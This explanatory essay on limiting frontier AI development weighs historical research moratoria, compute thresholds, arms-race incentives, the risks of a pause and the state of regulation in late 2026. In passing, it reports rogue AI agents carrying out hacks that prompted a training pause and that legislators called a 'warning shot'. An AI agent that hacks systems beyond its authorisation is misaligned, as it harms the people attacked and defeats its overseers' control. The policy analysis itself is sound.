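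Some work that could lead to mirror bacteria is valuable. BBC Science Focus explains that mirror proteins might make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body than ordinary ones. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that people still had to work out which enabling technologies to control. Anyone drafting a limit on AI also has to work out which technologies it should cover.

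### What helped limits last

The limits that lasted applied to work that few laboratories could do, that outsiders could often see, and that had little money in it, and scientists who broke the rules could lose their careers. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only six cases and people forget proposed limits that never took effect. Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, recalls that many people in the 1920s and 1930s called for moratoriums on research that might destroy jobs, and none took place.

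Few laboratories could work with recombinant DNA in 1975. The technology was only a few years old, as Grace points out in a case study of Asilomar, so Berg's committee could reach most of the relevant researchers by publishing a letter. The most advanced AI also comes from a handful of companies, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the best chips. But once a developer publishes a finished model, or a thief copies it, a later agreement among the big companies won't get it back.

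*Visible work.* A cloned or edited child would eventually be hard to hide, and regulators can inspect a fertility clinic. A large data centre is easy to find because of its size and because it uses as much electricity as a town. However, an outsider can't tell whether its chips are training a forbidden superintelligence or a permitted medical system without inspecting the work itself.

*Weak commercial demand.* Of the conditions that help a limit hold, AI is furthest from meeting this one. In September 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward potentially record-breaking stock offerings, although OpenAI said it would wait while it continued its safety work. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers yet "not concerned enough" to delay Anthropic's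 offering. Anthropic went public in November. Research on 15-day-old embryos had no shareholders, but a limit on AI would now have to survive the objections of shareholders who paid for growth.

A biologist who breaks the rules may lose grants, a university post and access to journals, but AI developers need none of these. The closest substitute for such sanctions may be competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may spread responsible practices, but it is unlikely to make a company abandon a very profitable product.

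Another difference is that a single breach of a ban on superintelligence might cause human extinction, whereas the ban on heritable gene editing survived He's breach because he harmed, at most, a few children. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks a ban on superintelligence, it has only about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. But the average wait before a breach is also 50 years, far longer than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger, so a ban can be well worth having even if it is too weak to rely on forever.

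### Computing power as something to count

AI regulators have a convenient measure of danger in the number of operations used to train a model, whereas biologists have no such measure for experiments. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips, which would use roughly 40 megawatts of power with their cooling and supporting equipment. A company would struggle to hide a facility that large, and an inspector could check how many chips it had bought.

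But the count measures how much computing developers use, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a fifth each year, an invented but not extreme figure, developers would need only 1/625 as much after four years. About 46 of the same chips could supply that in 100 days. A fixed threshold would then exclude a model as capable as those it was meant to cover.

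Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to inspect more and more small operators, including universities and hospitals. They could also restrict the publication of better methods, but that would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Counting computers is therefore likely to work better for a limit that delays development by a few years than for a permanent ban.

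### The arms race

The most common objection is that stopping alone would put anyone at too great a disadvantage. *Pacing the Frontier* mentions the pressure on both companies and countries, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

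Whether the AI race is really like this depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Let the value to a country of mutual restraint be 1, the value of winning the race alone be *W*, and the value of a catastrophe be 0. Let *x* be the chance that racing alone ends in catastrophe. If its rival stops, the country also does better to stop when

1 > (1 − *x*) × *W*.

Leaders don't want to race against a rival who has stopped if they think the danger is great enough. If winning is worth twice as much as mutual restraint, the risk *x* has to be above 50%. If winning is worth only a fifth more, a risk of 17% is enough. Leaders may still race if they think the rival is cheating, so they need a way to check.

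In *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), President Trump likens fears about AI to a hoax and says that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it leads China "by a lot". A large lead is a better argument for slowing down than against it. Suppose American companies worked at three-quarters of their present speed for two years while Chinese companies did not slow at all. The Americans would lose six months of their lead, so they would still be ahead if they had started with a year's lead, but not if they had started with three months'.

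For this reason, Amodei ranks possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach. Huamani and Chan report that he thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still, and a full pause hardest. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, calls the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" at present.

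The history of arms control supports both of them. Each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to bring it about, secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme for almost two decades afterwards. The West learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors. A treaty that limited large data centres would be easier to verify than one that limited research, because data centres, like silos, are harder to hide than the methods for training a model.

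Companies can sometimes stop at least some of their work alone. Nolan (2026) reported one case that September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has not offered to stop all its work alone, because competitors would overtake it and the wider danger would remain. The pause it would support requires leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part. The two countries have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, according to Amodei.

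### How a limit could backfire

A limit that only careful people obey leaves the research to reckless people. He Jiankui used edited human embryos to start pregnancies, which more responsible scientists had agreed not to do, and he did the editing badly. If a voluntary pause on AI stopped Anthropic and OpenAI but not a company with weaker safeguards, it might increase the danger. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary limits, but it favours a law that applies to everyone over no limit at all.

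A pause could also make AI development more dangerous once it ends. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and companies stop large training runs for two years, they will have four times as much computing power when they resume. Progress might then come in one jump, leaving less time to notice problems between one model and the next. Governments could reduce this danger by restricting chip production too, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs.

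Another worry is who would control the limit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country agree on how fast everyone may advance, under a waiver from the antitrust law that normally stops competitors from doing this. Gomez has a commercial interest, but he is right that established companies often benefit from rules they helped write. A public regulator could instead set the limit and exempt developers who use little computing power.

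That would move the power to governments. An agency that can inspect every large data centre could misuse what it learns, and an international one might need force to uphold the limit. Silk quotes Yudkowsky's view that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If such a strike started a war between nuclear powers, it could cause one of the catastrophes the limit was meant to prevent. But an unrestricted race also concentrates power, in whichever company or state wins it. The choice depends partly on which concentration of power people could more easily correct. In a democracy, voters and courts have some control over a regulator.

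### What exists at the end of 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need the Commission's permission to train or release a model.

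The United States relies mostly on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 30 September 2026) reports that the president and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Some states have passed laws. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot".

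Outside evaluators have also started work inside companies. In October Anthropic let in six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company can demand narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that let it remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. Karpf points out that these evaluators are not backed by the government penalties that make bank supervisors effective. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that such auditing would be "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

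Proposals for a ban have made much less progress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence and would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency was ready to review it. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

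The bill defines superintelligence so broadly that it includes any AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some systems people already use arguably qualify, and the agency would have to supervise their destruction. A narrower definition would be easier to defend, but companies might also find it easier to avoid.

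Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive. In November, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain. He wants risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The table compares these measures with the review of new drugs, which Moreno suggested as a model in his essay for The Hastings Center.

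| Measure | Legally binding? | Does an outsider have to approve a release? | Who else can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug review | Yes | Yes, and trials on people also need clearance | The Food and Drug Administration |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | The European Commission, within the EU |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | No | Nobody |
| White House accord | No | No | Nobody |
| US bill to ban superintelligence | It would be | Yes, for advanced AI that the bill still allowed | A new federal agency |

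Unlike a drug company, an AI company in Europe can release its product without prior approval, and the Commission then has to find a reason to intervene. Intervening after release may be adequate for a model that gives biased advice, since the company can withdraw or correct it. It is much less useful against a system that could cause irreversible harm during training.

Drug review, too, began in response to a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. In 1962 it also required proof that drugs work, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Garekar thinks that significant AI legislation is also unlikely before a major incident. Medicine gained a strong regulator this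 way, but only because many people were still alive after the early disasters to demand one.
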